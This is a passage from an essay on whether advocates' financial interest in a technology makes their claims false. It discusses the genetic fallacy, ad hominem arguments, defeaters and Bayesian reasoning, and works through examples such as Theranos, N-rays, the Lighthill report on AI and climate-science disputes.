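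Researchers also write differently once they have the money. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Strategic decoupling between grant and publication language in AI and cancer research*, matched 400 Chinese and American grant abstracts with the most cited paper from each project, and had a language model score both for grand claims about national needs and social impact. The papers scored much lower than the grant abstracts, especially in artificial intelligence. This fits the idea that researchers make such claims to win funding, but sincere enthusiasts would also write differently in the two, because a proposal is supposed to describe what the work might achieve, while a paper reports what it did achieve. Using the most cited papers also leaves out projects that produced little.

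Optimists may also be more likely to choose the field. A student who thinks fusion power is hopeless will probably study something else, so fusion researchers would be unusually hopeful even if nobody paid them to exaggerate. To test this, we could survey students before they specialise and again after they have built a career. If the field attracts optimists, those who join it should already be more hopeful than their classmates. If rent-seeking is responsible, their public forecasts should become more optimistic once their salaries depend on those forecasts. One physicist Soto-Sanfiel and colleagues spoke to had worked in several heavily promoted fields but said "I didn't choose them", which suggests that at least some people end up in such fields by chance.

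If applicants use bold language because funders ask for it, their wording should change when the instructions change, even if the amount of money stays the same. Millar and colleagues compared only overall trends, but someone could test this by matching each proposal to the call it answered. If the wording did follow the instructions, applicants would still have a profit motive, since they follow instructions to win funding. But the funder would be partly responsible for the bold wording, which would be weak evidence of how the applicant sees the project.

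Some apparent hype is also convention. The 4gravitons physics blog post *Hype, Incentives, and Culture* (2025) points out that an enthusiastic endorsement in one industry might sound dismissive in another. If every reviewer knows that "groundbreaking" means "good", the word misleads only outsiders. We could test this by asking reviewers and members of the public to read the same abstract and estimate how large an advance it describes.

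Press offices and journalists can add exaggeration that the researcher never wanted. One physicist told Soto-Sanfiel and colleagues that a marketing team never published news of a breakthrough because the physicist refused to let them hype it. Another had given up fighting the press office and now only checks that each sentence is true, so the text can still give the misleading overall impression that Intemann describes. We can find out where the exaggeration enters by comparing the paper, the researcher's draft, the press release and the news story. If it first appears in the press release, the researcher's interest doesn't explain it, though the university's interest in publicity may.

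Sociologists of technology offer another explanation for hype, which is that public promises help people coordinate. Suppose a company could make refrigerators for quantum computers but has no customers until other companies build the processors, and those companies are waiting for the refrigerators. If they all believe a forecast that useful machines will arrive in ten years, they all have a reason to start, and the forecast can come true partly because they believed it. *The Quantum Hype in the Scientific Sphere* (Karami and Cramer, 2026) reviews this research, known as the sociology of expectations, which studies how statements about the future circulate and attract people and money to a technology.

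Karami and Cramer also read 168 highly cited papers on quantum technology from 2007 to 2023. Of 152 passages that predicted a use for the technology, 86 were vague, such as promises of faster computation on "certain tasks", and only 13 were very specific. A vague promise doesn't help a refrigerator company decide what to build. It may be better for raising money, since a broad description can interest more people than a narrow one, as *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* (2026) points out. But the papers also contained 99 passages about intermediate milestones, such as hardware that can be scaled up, which could help companies plan.

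The same promise can coordinate investment and enrich the person who makes it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) says that hype drives investment and that people also spread it to profit from the excitement while it lasts. One way to separate the two motives is to look at what advocates do with their own money. A company that relies on a forecast to plan will buy equipment that pays off only if the forecast is roughly right, and will revise the date when a supplier falls behind. If it only wants other people's money, it can repeat the same forecast every year without buying anything.

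## Why a motive for a claim does not make the claim false

Suppose a critic has ruled out these other explanations and shown that a group of advocates promote their technology mainly for the money. The third step of the argument from rent-seeking goes from there to the conclusion that the idea is wrong. Written out in full, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Advocates gain if people believe the idea.
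2. The gain explains why they promote it.
3. If gain explains the promotion, the truth of the idea does not.
4. Therefore the idea is false.

People who promote a technology for a living usually do gain when others believe their claims, but this is true whether or not the claims are sound. The designer of a safe bridge also gains if the council believes it will stand. It also matters what the gain depends on. A consultant paid this month for an enthusiastic report profits if the client believes it, whether or not the technology ever works. An engineer who holds shares they can't sell for ten years profits mainly if the technology works.

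The second premise may be true of only part of what advocates say. Gain may explain why some quantum physicists publicly promise in five years what they privately expect in 20, but it doesn't explain the private expectation.

### Gain and truth can both explain a claim

The third premise implies that gain and truth can't both explain a claim, but often they do. Suppose a landowner pays a geologist $5,000 to find out whether there is lithium under a field, and the geologist reports that there is. The fee explains the report, because nobody would have written one without it, but so does the lithium, because the geologist would have reported finding none if the drill cores had contained none.

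Now suppose the landowner wants to sell the field and will pay only for a favourable report. A dishonest geologist will report lithium whatever the cores contain, but an honest one may drill and find it. We can't tell from the contract which of these happened. The third premise holds only if the geologist would have written the same report about a field with no lithium, and the critic has to show this separately, perhaps by finding that nobody drilled.

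Sometimes an idea is profitable to promote because it is true. A company advertises its vaccine to make money, but regulators let it sell the vaccine only because trials showed that it works.

But if nobody drilled, the report would have been the same with or without lithium. It is no evidence either way, and we should go back to whatever we thought before reading it. If the neighbouring fields are full of lithium, there is probably some in this one too. So even when the third premise is true, it implies only that the promotion is no evidence for the idea. To conclude that the idea is false, the critic also needs the premise that people who promote ideas for gain are usually wrong.

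In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) distinguishes unreliable ways of forming beliefs from "anti-reliable" ones, which produce false beliefs much more often than true ones. Believing whatever a magic eight-ball answers is unreliable, but the ball still gives the right answer to half of all yes-or-no questions. Always believing the opposite of what experts say is anti-reliable, and we could reasonably infer that beliefs formed this way are mostly false. Klement thinks anti-reliable methods are rare and sees little reason to count wishful thinking among them.

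The eight-ball is right this often only because its questions have two possible answers. If an advocate invents a forecast that a fusion plant will open in Ohio in March 2034 and sell electricity at four cents a unit, the forecast is almost certainly false, but the advocate's greed did not make it any less likely. It was already improbable because the plant could open in many other months or places, charge many other prices, or never open at all.

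A critic may also have records showing that companies in some field nearly always predict dates that are too early. That record is a good reason to think their next date is probably too early as well, whatever their motive, and it would count equally against forecasters who had nothing to gain.

### Undercutting and rebutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished undercutting defeaters from rebutting defeaters. In an example from *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock 1994), an object looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. You then learn that red lights are shining on it, and that such lights can make things look red when they aren't. This is an undercutting defeater because it removes your reason for thinking the object is red, but gives you no reason to think it is some other colour. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. If a friend carried the object outside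 and told you it was white in daylight, that would be a rebutting defeater.

The same thing happens with testimony. In an example from Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, an ornithologist called Herbert tells you that not all swans are white. Simon, whom you consider very reliable, then tells you that Herbert is incompetent. You should no longer rely on Herbert, but he may have been right by accident. (He was, because Australia has black swans.)

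If Simon had said that Herbert was taking money from people who sell black swans, it would have had much the same effect. A charge of rent-seeking is likewise at most an undercutter, which can remove a reason to believe an advocate's claim but gives no reason to believe the opposite. A rebutter does give such a reason, so it has to be about the technology, like the calculation that ten square metres of electricity-generating window would produce only 3 watts.

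The difference matters most when there are several reasons to believe something. Pollock notes that a rebutter counts against every inference to the same conclusion, while an undercutter counts against only one. Suppose a founder says a new chip is fast, and a rival laboratory has measured the chip and agrees. If we learn that the founder is greedy, we should disregard the founder's word, but we still have the rival's measurement. Claims of principle often have this kind of independent support, because many people without shares in the company have studied the same physics. Claims of timing often rest on the word of the people building the device, so a charge of rent-seeking weakens them more.

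Pointing out that someone has a motive to make a claim sometimes gives no good reason to doubt it. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) discusses a case from the philosopher David Christensen. At a contest for school musicians, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, but the man next to you thinks the reverse. You then find out that he is Aksel's father, and you discount his opinion. Ballantyne adds that the father might be a professional contest judge with special training in avoiding favouritism, in which case you would no longer have good reason to think him biased. So even if you know that something tends to bias people and that it applies to this person, you can't discount his opinion on that basis if you also know of something that counteracts it.

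A contract that lets an outside laboratory test the device and publish whatever it finds might offset an advocate's motive to exaggerate. If the advocate has published a mathematical proof, readers can check each line without trusting the advocate. Undercutting can also be partial, since McGrath counts a reduction in support as defeat, as well as a complete loss. The word of most advocates with something to gain is probably weaker evidence than a neutral person's, but still some evidence.

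### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

Philosophers would say that a critic who concludes a claim is false because of the motive behind it commits the genetic fallacy. ("Genetic" here refers to origin.) Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019) traces the term to a 1934 logic textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who mainly had two other mistakes in mind. One was to assume that what is logically simplest must have come first in time, as in stories about how "primitive" people must have invented language. The other was to substitute the history of a science or institution for an analysis of its logical structure.

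Four years later, Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, how someone came to a theory, from the context of justification, whether the evidence supports it. He had lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and was writing in Istanbul. Srinivasan reports that he seems to have drawn the distinction partly to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. She adds that if Reichenbach was right, why he drew the distinction has no bearing on whether it is a good one.

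Later logic books gave the term "genetic fallacy" its present, broader meaning, and *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) collects several of their definitions. The Blog of the APA's *why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) gives an example in which the party with the financial interest commits the fallacy. Researchers in Nazi Germany discovered that smoking harms bystanders. When Western countries considered smoking bans much later, the tobacco industry drew attention to the Nazi precedent. The researchers had been right about the harm, and by then there was plenty of other evidence for it.

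In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to a closely related habit, which is to assume your opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining the error. The imaginary Ezekiel Bulver learned it as a boy, when his father said that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third and his mother replied, "You say that because you are a man." Lewis also gave the example of a man who thinks he has a large bank balance. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, you have to check his sums. If they are wrong, his wishes may explain the mistake, but you can't work out the balance by examining his wishes.

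Lewis did not object to explaining an error by motive, provided that someone had found the error first. Rent-seeking can explain very well why people keep promoting a machine that others have shown to be useless. A critic goes wrong by offering this explanation without first showing that the machine is useless. Ballantyne describes a version of this mistake in ordinary disagreements: I am right, so you are wrong, and since you are neither ignorant nor stupid, you must be biased. Anyone who reasons like this can dismiss every opponent, including people who know far more than they do.

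Some philosophers have defended judging beliefs by their origins, within limits. Margaret Crouch published *A "Limited" Defense of the Genetic Fallacy* in 1993, and Klement argues that the textbook rule against such judgments is too simple. Origins matter when they are connected to the truth of the belief. If I believe the cat is on the mat because I am looking at it in good light, the cause of my belief is a good reason to think it true. To show from a belief's origin that it is false, a critic would need to show that its cause tends to produce false beliefs. Crouch had earlier considered whether some feminist writers were making this kind of argument about male-biased ways of thinking, and she thought the argument faced serious problems.

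Klement also describes a case in which it is fair to attack motives, which is when people's belief in a claim is offered as evidence for it. An advocate of quantum computing might say that investors have put in billions of dollars, and that the best explanation is that they have seen convincing results. A critic can reply that a subsidy, or the hope of selling the shares before the results come in, would explain the investment better. The investors' motives are relevant here because the advocate treated the investment as evidence. If the critic is right, the argument from investment fails, but whether quantum computers work is as open as it was before.

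### Four cases

If having an interest made a claim false, nobody with an interest would ever be right. History has examples of all four combinations.

Elizabeth Holmes owned about half of Theranos when investors valued the company at $9 billion. She claimed that its machines could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. They could not do so reliably, and in 2016 the company voided two years of results from them. People could have guessed her financial motive from the start, but it took evidence about the machines to show that they didn't work.

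The promoters of British railways in the 1840s had a great deal to gain and were badly wrong about what shareholders would earn, but they were right about the principle and engineering of steam railways. They lobbied Parliament for the right to build, which is rent-seeking on most definitions, and some of them deceived their shareholders. George Hudson, the most famous, paid dividends out of capital to make his companies look profitable. Share prices more than halved between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had authorised. But the railways worked, and by 1850 Britain had about 6,000 miles of them.

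A claim can be false even when the person making it has no evident financial interest in it. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced the discovery of N-rays, a kind of radiation that does not exist. He said he detected them by watching for a slight brightening of a faint light, and dozens of other scientists soon reported seeing it too. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. The observers went on reporting the same spectrum. Blondlot had a reputation to gain, as any scientist does, but he seems to have been sincere.

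Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, had no evident financial interest in his theory of inheritance, and he was right. He crossed round-seeded peas with wrinkled-seeded ones and, in the second generation, counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled, close to three to one. He explained the ratio by supposing that each plant inherits one factor from each parent. He published in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored the work until 1900. It became the basis of modern genetics.

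These cases show that a claim can be true even if the person making it has an interest in it, and a single case would be enough to show that. But they don't rule out a statistical link between interest and falsehood. Suppose 95 percent of claims by interested people were false, and only 5 percent of claims by everyone else. There would still be true and false claims from both groups, and a writer could pick an example of each.

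To measure the statistical link between financial interest and false claims, someone would have to take every technology that the trade press covered in, say, 1990, record who had money at stake, and check which claims came true. Famous cases can't replace this survey because we remember people like Mendel, who had no financial interest, for being right, and nobody keeps a list of similarly disinterested people who were wrong.

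### Debunking arguments

The critic can find better support in epistemology, where philosophers discuss debunking arguments, which are arguments that a belief is unjustified because of what caused it. Guy Kahane's 2011 paper *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* sets out the usual form. The first premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief, and the second is that this process does not track the truth. The conclusion is that the person's belief is unjustified.

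Srinivasan finds this kind of reasoning in Xenophanes, a Greek philosopher before Socrates, who observed that the Greeks gave their gods human bodies and that horses would draw their gods as horses if they could. She calls the cause of such a belief "alethically indifferent", which means we have no independent reason to think it tends to produce true beliefs on the subject. But she notes that the gods might still look human.

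The argument has force when applied to hype. Suppose someone believes that fusion will power cities by 2040 only because of a series of company videos, then learns that the company would have made the same videos whatever the state of its reactor. They should give up the belief. Many people's opinions about new technologies probably rest on little more than this kind of promotion. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives the related advice to be extremely suspicious if you still believe things you first learned from a source you later rejected.

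Someone who gives up a belief can suspend judgement instead of believing the opposite. Pollock recommends this when two equally reliable friends come in from outside and one says it is raining while the other says it is sunny. Similarly, someone who stops believing that there will be fusion by 2040 needs a further reason to believe that there won't be.

A claim can be true even if someone was paid to make it. Suppose a battery company pays a lobbyist to say that sodium batteries will outsell lithium ones by 2035, and a lithium mining company pays another lobbyist to say that they won't. Neither lobbyist has looked at any evidence. One of them must still be right, because sodium batteries either will or won't outsell lithium ones by then. Both lobbyists were paid, so we can't tell which one is right from the payments.

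Someone who stops trusting the promoters of a wild invention may conclude that it won't work. That is often reasonable, because most wild inventions fail, but this was already a reason for doubt before the promoters said anything. If an invention seemed likely to work from the start, disregarding its promoters would leave us thinking that it probably will.

A debunking argument also applies only to people whose belief depends on the suspect source. The person who watched the videos should suspend judgement, but a plasma physicist who has checked the reactor's measurements has a different reason for the same belief. To debunk the idea in general, a critic would have to show that nobody has good evidence for it, which requires examining the evidence.

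Some philosophers doubt that debunking arguments work even against the individual believer. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with someone who believes a friend's baby is a boy because they remember that the baby is called Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it, so explaining what caused a belief need not discredit it. Srinivasan counts herself and White among those who see no plausible way to argue from a belief's indifferent origin to a lack of knowledge.

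She argues, in part, that the two sides will describe a belief's origin differently. In her example, a critic says that she holds feminist beliefs because of her political education, and she replies that she holds them because she has reflected on women's experiences. We would have to take a view on the disputed beliefs before we could decide which method she is using.

The same difficulty arises with an engineer at a fusion company. A critic says the engineer believes whatever pays the salary, while the engineer claims to follow the test results. In this case, we can check how the engineer responded to past results. The critic is probably right about the engineer if the engineer kept praising a design after its magnets had failed every test, but probably wrong if the engineer abandoned two earlier designs after bad results, even though this hurt their career.

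## Ad hominem arguments in technical debate

A circumstantial ad hominem answers a claim or argument by pointing to the speaker's interest or position, as when a critic responds to the fusion engineer by citing the engineer's salary. Logic textbooks usually list it as a fallacy, closely related to the genetic fallacy, but some philosophers of argument say it is often a sensible warning.

### From concessions to personal attack

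*Argumentum ad hominem* is Latin for "argument to the man", and for most of its history it did not mean a personal attack. David Hitchcock's *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* (2006) traces the idea to Aristotle, who distinguished an absolute proof from a proof relative to a particular person, which starts from things that person already accepts. By the seventeenth century logicians commonly used the Latin phrase for the second kind of proof, and in 1689 John Locke described it as pressing someone "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions".

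Suppose an inventor tells a parliament that no company should sell a battery tested for less than five years, then asks permission to sell one tested for two. A rival who thinks two years is plenty can still point out that, by the inventor's own rule, this battery must wait. The inventor then has to drop the rule, withdraw the request or explain why this battery is different. But the rival has not shown anyone else that the battery should wait, since other people may not accept the rule.

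The meaning of "ad hominem" began to widen in the early nineteenth century. In his 1826 logic textbook, Richard Whately reported that other writers loosely applied the phrase to arguments about a person's circumstances, character or past conduct. In his best-known example, people accuse a sportsman of cruelty for killing hares for amusement, and he asks why they eat meat. Whately thought the reply was fair, because the accusers must then explain how killing for food differs from killing for sport. He considered it a fallacy only if the sportsman claims to have proved to everyone that his hobby is acceptable. According to Hitchcock, Whately was apparently the first logician in more than 23 centuries to call any use of the argument fallacious.

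Augustus De Morgan wrote in 1847 that arguments of this kind generally answer the wrong point. By 1882, William Stanley Jevons had defined the ad hominem as an argument that rests on "the character or position of those engaged in it" instead of the merits of the case, and classed it as a fallacy in itself. One of his examples is a solicitor's advice to a barrister, "No case; abuse the plaintiff's attorney." Twentieth-century textbooks kept this meaning, and most dropped the older one.

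### Bentham on bad motives

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham condemned attacks on motive, though he did not call them ad hominem arguments, in a treatise on political fallacies published in English in 1824. He described how politicians draw attention away from a proposed law by saying that its proposer has bad motives, a bad character or disreputable friends, and then conclude that the law is bad.

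Bentham objected that attacking a law's supporters works as well against the best law as against the worst. The House of Commons had 658 members, so even an excellent bill would probably have a few scoundrels among its supporters. Anyone who always opposes what a scoundrel supports also gives him power over them, because he can make them reject a good bill by praising it.

Bentham added that motives are hidden, and that the hope of personal gain is no objection to a harmless law. If the proposer profits and nobody suffers, the profit is a benefit like any other. This argument assumes that the law does no harm, whereas a rent-seeker's profit often comes at other people's expense. In those cases, a critic can object to the harm itself. For example, a building code that makes everyone buy electricity-generating windows harms house-buyers, and a critic can say so without discussing why the manufacturer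 wants it.

Bentham thought that interests mattered. He expected judges to resist any reform that threatened legal fees, because they kept part of the money. He also advised lawmakers to design every public office on the assumption that its holder would abuse it whenever they could gain from doing so. He did not consider this assumption insulting, because it applied to everyone.

### Whether it is a fallacy

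The textbook objection to the circumstantial ad hominem is that a speaker's interest has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Hitchcock agrees that it would be a mistake to treat an allegation of bias as proof that a claim is false, but he doubts that people make this mistake. He uses the philosopher Trudy Govier's definition of a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that is both common and deceptive. To show that the circumstantial ad hominem meets this definition, someone would have to find real examples and interpret them fairly.

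Hitchcock examines two ad hominem arguments from a dispute over the seal hunt. In 2006 an executive of the Fur Council of Canada wrote to a newspaper attacking the character of Brigitte Bardot, who was campaigning against the hunt. Another reader replied sarcastically that no one would ever accuse the executive of protecting the fur industry's profits. Hitchcock thinks the reply was a fair attempt to weaken the executive's credentials, as he had tried to weaken Bardot's. The reader also gave separate reasons for opposing the hunt.

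The other example comes from a 2005 talk by Howard Barker, a cloud physicist at the Meteorological Service of Canada. He wrote on one slide that almost all criticisms of climate predictions were backed by "people with much to lose if policies are changed". Hitchcock later suggested to him by email that such remarks usually serve as a warning to scrutinise the opponent's argument. "Exactly!" Barker replied. He had wanted the audience to note each author's affiliation and the quality of the citations.

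Two examples are thin evidence that people rarely make the mistake, and Hitchcock's email suggested the answer he received. When Barker was asked at the talk what the audience should conclude, he said only that the critics were "not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth". Some listeners may well have concluded that the critics were wrong. The everyday argument from rent-seeking ends with "so the technology is bogus", which is the conclusion Hitchcock thinks people avoid. But he is right that we should find out what a speaker is concluding before we call the argument a fallacy.

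The philosopher Douglas Walton thought that an ad hominem argument could be good or bad. To tell which, he proposed critical questions about whether there is good evidence for the charge, whether the person's character or interest matters in this kind of discussion, and whether the critic concludes that we should reject the claim outright or only give the speaker's word less weight.

Suppose a critic says that a fusion company's chief scientist forecasts a working plant by 2035 only because the scientist owns a large stake in the company. We would check whether the scientist owns that stake, whether we are relying on the scientist's word or on measurements that other laboratories have repeated, and whether the critic claims only to have weakened the support for the forecast or to have shown that it is false.

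These questions may not undo the damage of an unfair attack. Audrey Yap argued in 2013 that an attack based on an unjustified bias can still affect our judgement after we have recognised the bias. *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments* (Bondy, 2016) illustrates her point with Sue, whose opponent says that she is a typical woman and therefore bad at reasoning. Nobody in the audience accepts this as a reply to her argument, but it reminds them of a stereotype, and they may then expect more proof from her. Bondy adds that undeserved trust can last in the same way. He says people kept associating Donald Trump's name with business success even when they had his companies' bankruptcies in mind.

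Yap's point concerns prejudices about social groups, so it may not apply to a false charge of greed. But the greedy entrepreneur is a stereotype too, and the suspicion could plausibly last after the charge is shown to be false. One precaution is to judge an argument before finding out who wrote it, as some journals ask their reviewers to do.

### Arguments, testimony and decisions

An engineer who owns shares in a hydrogen company tells a city council that the company's plant can fuel the city's buses. The 40 buses each use 20 kilograms of hydrogen a day, or 800 kilograms in total, and the plant produces 1,000. She says she watched the storage tanks pass their pressure test. She also sits on the committee that will award the contract.

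Her shares make no difference to the multiplication, which any councillor can check. They are a reason to look for something she left out, such as the days when the plant closes for maintenance, but an omission would be just as serious if she owned no shares. The councillors have only her word for the pressure test, so her shares are a good reason to ask for the certificate. She should leave the committee even if everything she said is true, because the public can't tell whether the shares influenced her vote.

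Most real arguments rely on some testimony. The figure of 20 kilograms, for example, may come from the engineer's own trials. Bondy therefore thinks a speaker's interest can be a legitimate objection to an argument. If listeners have to take a premise on trust, and the speaker gains when they accept it, they can reasonably remain sceptical of it. But he doubts that the speaker's interest can ever be an objection to the step from the premises to the conclusion.

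Garssen (2008), in *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks*, also thinks personal criticism is fair when it tests a claim to authority. If the engineer says the council should trust her because she has built ten of these plants, a councillor may ask whether she has, and whether she is impartial. The same questions would be a fallacy if they were meant to stop her from presenting her view at all.

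Conflict-of-interest rules concern whose testimony to trust and who is fit to make decisions. When a medical journal makes authors disclose their consulting fees, readers learn about the people whose word they are taking. When a city bars officials from voting on contracts with their own companies, it protects the decision from their private interests, much as Bentham recommended. Neither rule implies that the paper is wrong or the company's bid is bad. A critic who discovers that half of a government's fusion advisers own shares in fusion companies has a strong case for replacing the advisers, but has not yet offered any evidence about fusion itself.

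### How strongly people react to an alleged interest

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) compared attacks on scientists with attacks on their evidence. They gave 439 American college students claims about medicine, energy and climate that were invented or obscure, so that the students would have no firm opinions about them. One claim, attributed to a Dr Martinez, was that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers.

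Each student rated twelve such claims on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". Six of the claims appeared alone, and each of the other six came with a different kind of criticism. For the foot powder, the criticism in one version was that the study had no control group, and in another that Martinez had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for more than eight years. Other versions contained accusations that he had fabricated data, in this study or an earlier one, or doubts about his competence. Barnes and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from across the United States. The table shows how far support fell, on average, compared with the same claims presented alone.

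| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the study | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Degree from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Reputation for sloppy work | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The alleged conflict of interest did about as much damage as the flaw in the study, and the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment. The two attacks on competence had no significant effect.

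The participants may have been reasoning well. They had little more than the scientist's word for each claim, so learning that a company paid him took away much of their reason to believe it. In one example from Barnes and colleagues, a claim presented alone received an average rating of 3.03. A fall in support of 0.6 would move this to about 3.6, close to the middle of the scale. We would expect roughly this result if people had stopped believing the claim without deciding it was false, although the average could include some who did decide that.

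The participants' reaction to the attacks on competence is harder to defend, because a sloppy researcher's results are also less reliable. Barnes and colleagues suggest that doubts about someone's honesty reduce trust more than doubts about their ability. If so, a critic who wants to persuade the public will do better to allege greed than carelessness, even when there is better evidence of carelessness. The participants never saw the studies, so the experiments don't show how much a charge of self-interest affects people who can check the evidence. They also don't show how large the fall in belief should have been, which other researchers have tried to work out with probability theory.

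### The Lighthill report

In 1972 the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill wrote a survey of artificial intelligence for the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science. He was an outsider to the field and spent two months on it. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies by four other scientists.

Lighthill saw some promise in research on industrial automation and in computer models of the brain. He was much more critical of work between these two fields, which he called "building robots" and which included general problem-solving programs. He mentioned a theory that men do creative work to compensate for being unable to give birth, and remarked that a robot would be the ideal compensation. As evidence, he pointed out that robots lived in a childlike world, where they played games and built towers of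 bricks. He called the theory highly uncertain and admitted that he might be quite wrong.

His own survey contains a better explanation for the bricks. The computers of the time were too weak to handle much more than a chessboard or a few coloured blocks on a table.

He also suggested that in countries where military agencies pay for research, scientists often avoid disagreeing in public because they hope to increase total funding. This is much closer to a charge of rent-seeking. If it was true, it gave the council a reason to be wary of unanimous praise from AI researchers, but not to think that their programs would fail.

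Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider. If each chess position allows about 30 legal moves, there are about 729 million ways to play the next six moves. For the next eight there are about 656 billion, or 900 times as many, so even a computer 100 times faster can't look two moves further ahead in the same time. Lighthill also argued that programs succeeded only when people supplied them with detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, and that attempts at machine translation had cost enormous sums and produced little of use.

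These technical points don't depend on why people build robots or whether the builders are men or women. There are 729 million ways to play the next six moves in either case.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, made the same distinction in his reply. He wrote that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the scientific value of the work, and gave a scientific reason for building robots. A machine that has to deal with the real world exposes problems that researchers would otherwise overlook, such as how messy most visual images are. He considered the combinatorial explosion Lighthill's only serious argument. He said AI researchers had known about it for years and were developing heuristics, or rules for searching only the promising possibilities, though nobody could yet know how far these would work.

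John McCarthy, who worked on AI at Stanford, did not mention the speculation about motherhood in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He replied that Lighthill had left out the field's main purpose, which was to study problem solving in its own right, whether by people, animals or machines. Lighthill had pointed out that conventional engineering could already land an aircraft more reliably than a human pilot. McCarthy answered that those systems relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that a machine would need AI to land on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows on it.

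McCarthy also conceded that researchers often got a computer to do something new and then published a paper that didn't explain how the program worked. He said some had invented general methods and made predictions that failed. These admissions are more credible than they would be from a rival, because he had an interest in the field's reputation. His point about the cows is an argument, so readers can judge it without trusting him.

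Later events showed which technical claims were right. Lighthill reported a general view that it was unrealistic to expect broad systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the twentieth century, and this view was right. But he also thought machine recognition of handwriting looked "completely out of reach", and by the 1990s banks were using neural networks to read cheques. McCarthy lost a £250 bet on the progress of chess programs by 1978, but in 1997 an IBM computer beat the world champion.

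The report badly damaged confidence in AI at British universities and at the council for almost a decade. AI researchers could have questioned the council's motives in return. It was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and a critical report would make them easier to refuse.

### Climate science and charges that both sides can make

In climate science, each side has accused the other of financial bias. Patrick Michaels, the climatologist who supported the public-choice case in Cato Unbound, argued that scientists who depend on government grants come to share the government's agenda. Barker's slide made the opposite charge, against people who would lose from climate policy. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress*, which covers research on climate scientists' mental health, likewise attributes attacks on these scientists largely to people and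 companies protecting financial or ideological interests.

Both charges could be true, but they need not be equally strong. A scientist usually keeps a grant whatever the research finds, while a coal company loses money if governments accept that warming is harmful. Michaels could reply that the whole field would lose funding if warming proved harmless, but this gives each scientist only a weak reason to exaggerate, because most of the benefit would go to other laboratories, as in Hillman and Ursprung's model of group lobbying. A scientist who proved that warming was harmless would also become famous. To compare the two interests properly, we would need to know a lot about how grants and careers work, and we would learn only whose word to trust more.

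It is usually quicker to look for evidence that doesn't depend on either side's word than to argue about motives. In 2011 the Berkeley Earth project, led by the physicist Richard Muller, published an analysis of temperature records. Muller had doubted earlier analyses, and part of his funding came from a foundation run by Charles Koch, whose company refines oil. The project found that the land had warmed by about 1°C since the 1950s, in line with other groups' results. Neither Koch's money nor government grants easily explains this result, and the project published its data so that others could check the work.

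*Source Related Argumentation Found in Science Websites* (Barnes, Neumann and Draznin-Nagy, 2020) counted accusations of financial interest on 69 popular web pages that argued about AIDS, climate change, genetically modified crops or vaccines. Pages that agreed with mainstream science made 33 such accusations, or 5.4 per 10,000 words. Pages that disagreed with it made 22, or 6.6 per 10,000 words.

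These rates are similar only because of vaccines, which account for 30 of the 33 mainstream charges. On the other three subjects combined, the charge appeared about five times as often in the dissenting pages, relative to the pages' length. On climate change, the mainstream pages contained only two charges and the dissenting pages four, too few to say much about that dispute.

Both sides can usually accuse each other of self-interest because an important technology creates losers as well as winners. If fusion works, the companies that build reactors will gain, and the companies that sell gas turbines may lose customers. A critic of fusion might work for a turbine company, compete for the same research budget or be selling a book about the fusion bubble. We can't tell from these interests which side is right.

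Questioning motives helps more when only one side has a stake in the outcome. Suppose a carmaker says that its new electric car can travel 600 kilometres on one charge, and a consumer association that takes no money from carmakers measures 450. It would be sensible to believe the association. Such independent judges are harder to find in a dispute about a new technology, because the people who know enough to judge it often work in the field or a competing one.

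## How much an advocate's interest should lower belief

If most of the people who understand a new technology also profit from it, we can't ignore them all, so we have to decide how much to trust their claims. According to probability theory, this depends mainly on how likely an advocate would be to make the same claim if it were false.

### Bayes' rule

A claim's prior is the probability we give it before considering a particular piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines the two:

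odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 0.20 means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Converting back, the probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Suppose a company claims that its new battery will last 20 years, and we give the claim a prior probability of 0.20. An engineer with no stake in the company examines the battery and endorses the claim. Engineers like her endorse 80 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, so the likelihood ratio is 8. Her endorsement raises the odds from 0.25 to 2, which is a probability of about 0.67.

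Suppose the endorsement comes from the company's sales director instead. He would endorse the claim 95 percent of the time if it were true and 90 percent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is only 1.06, so the probability rises to about 0.21.

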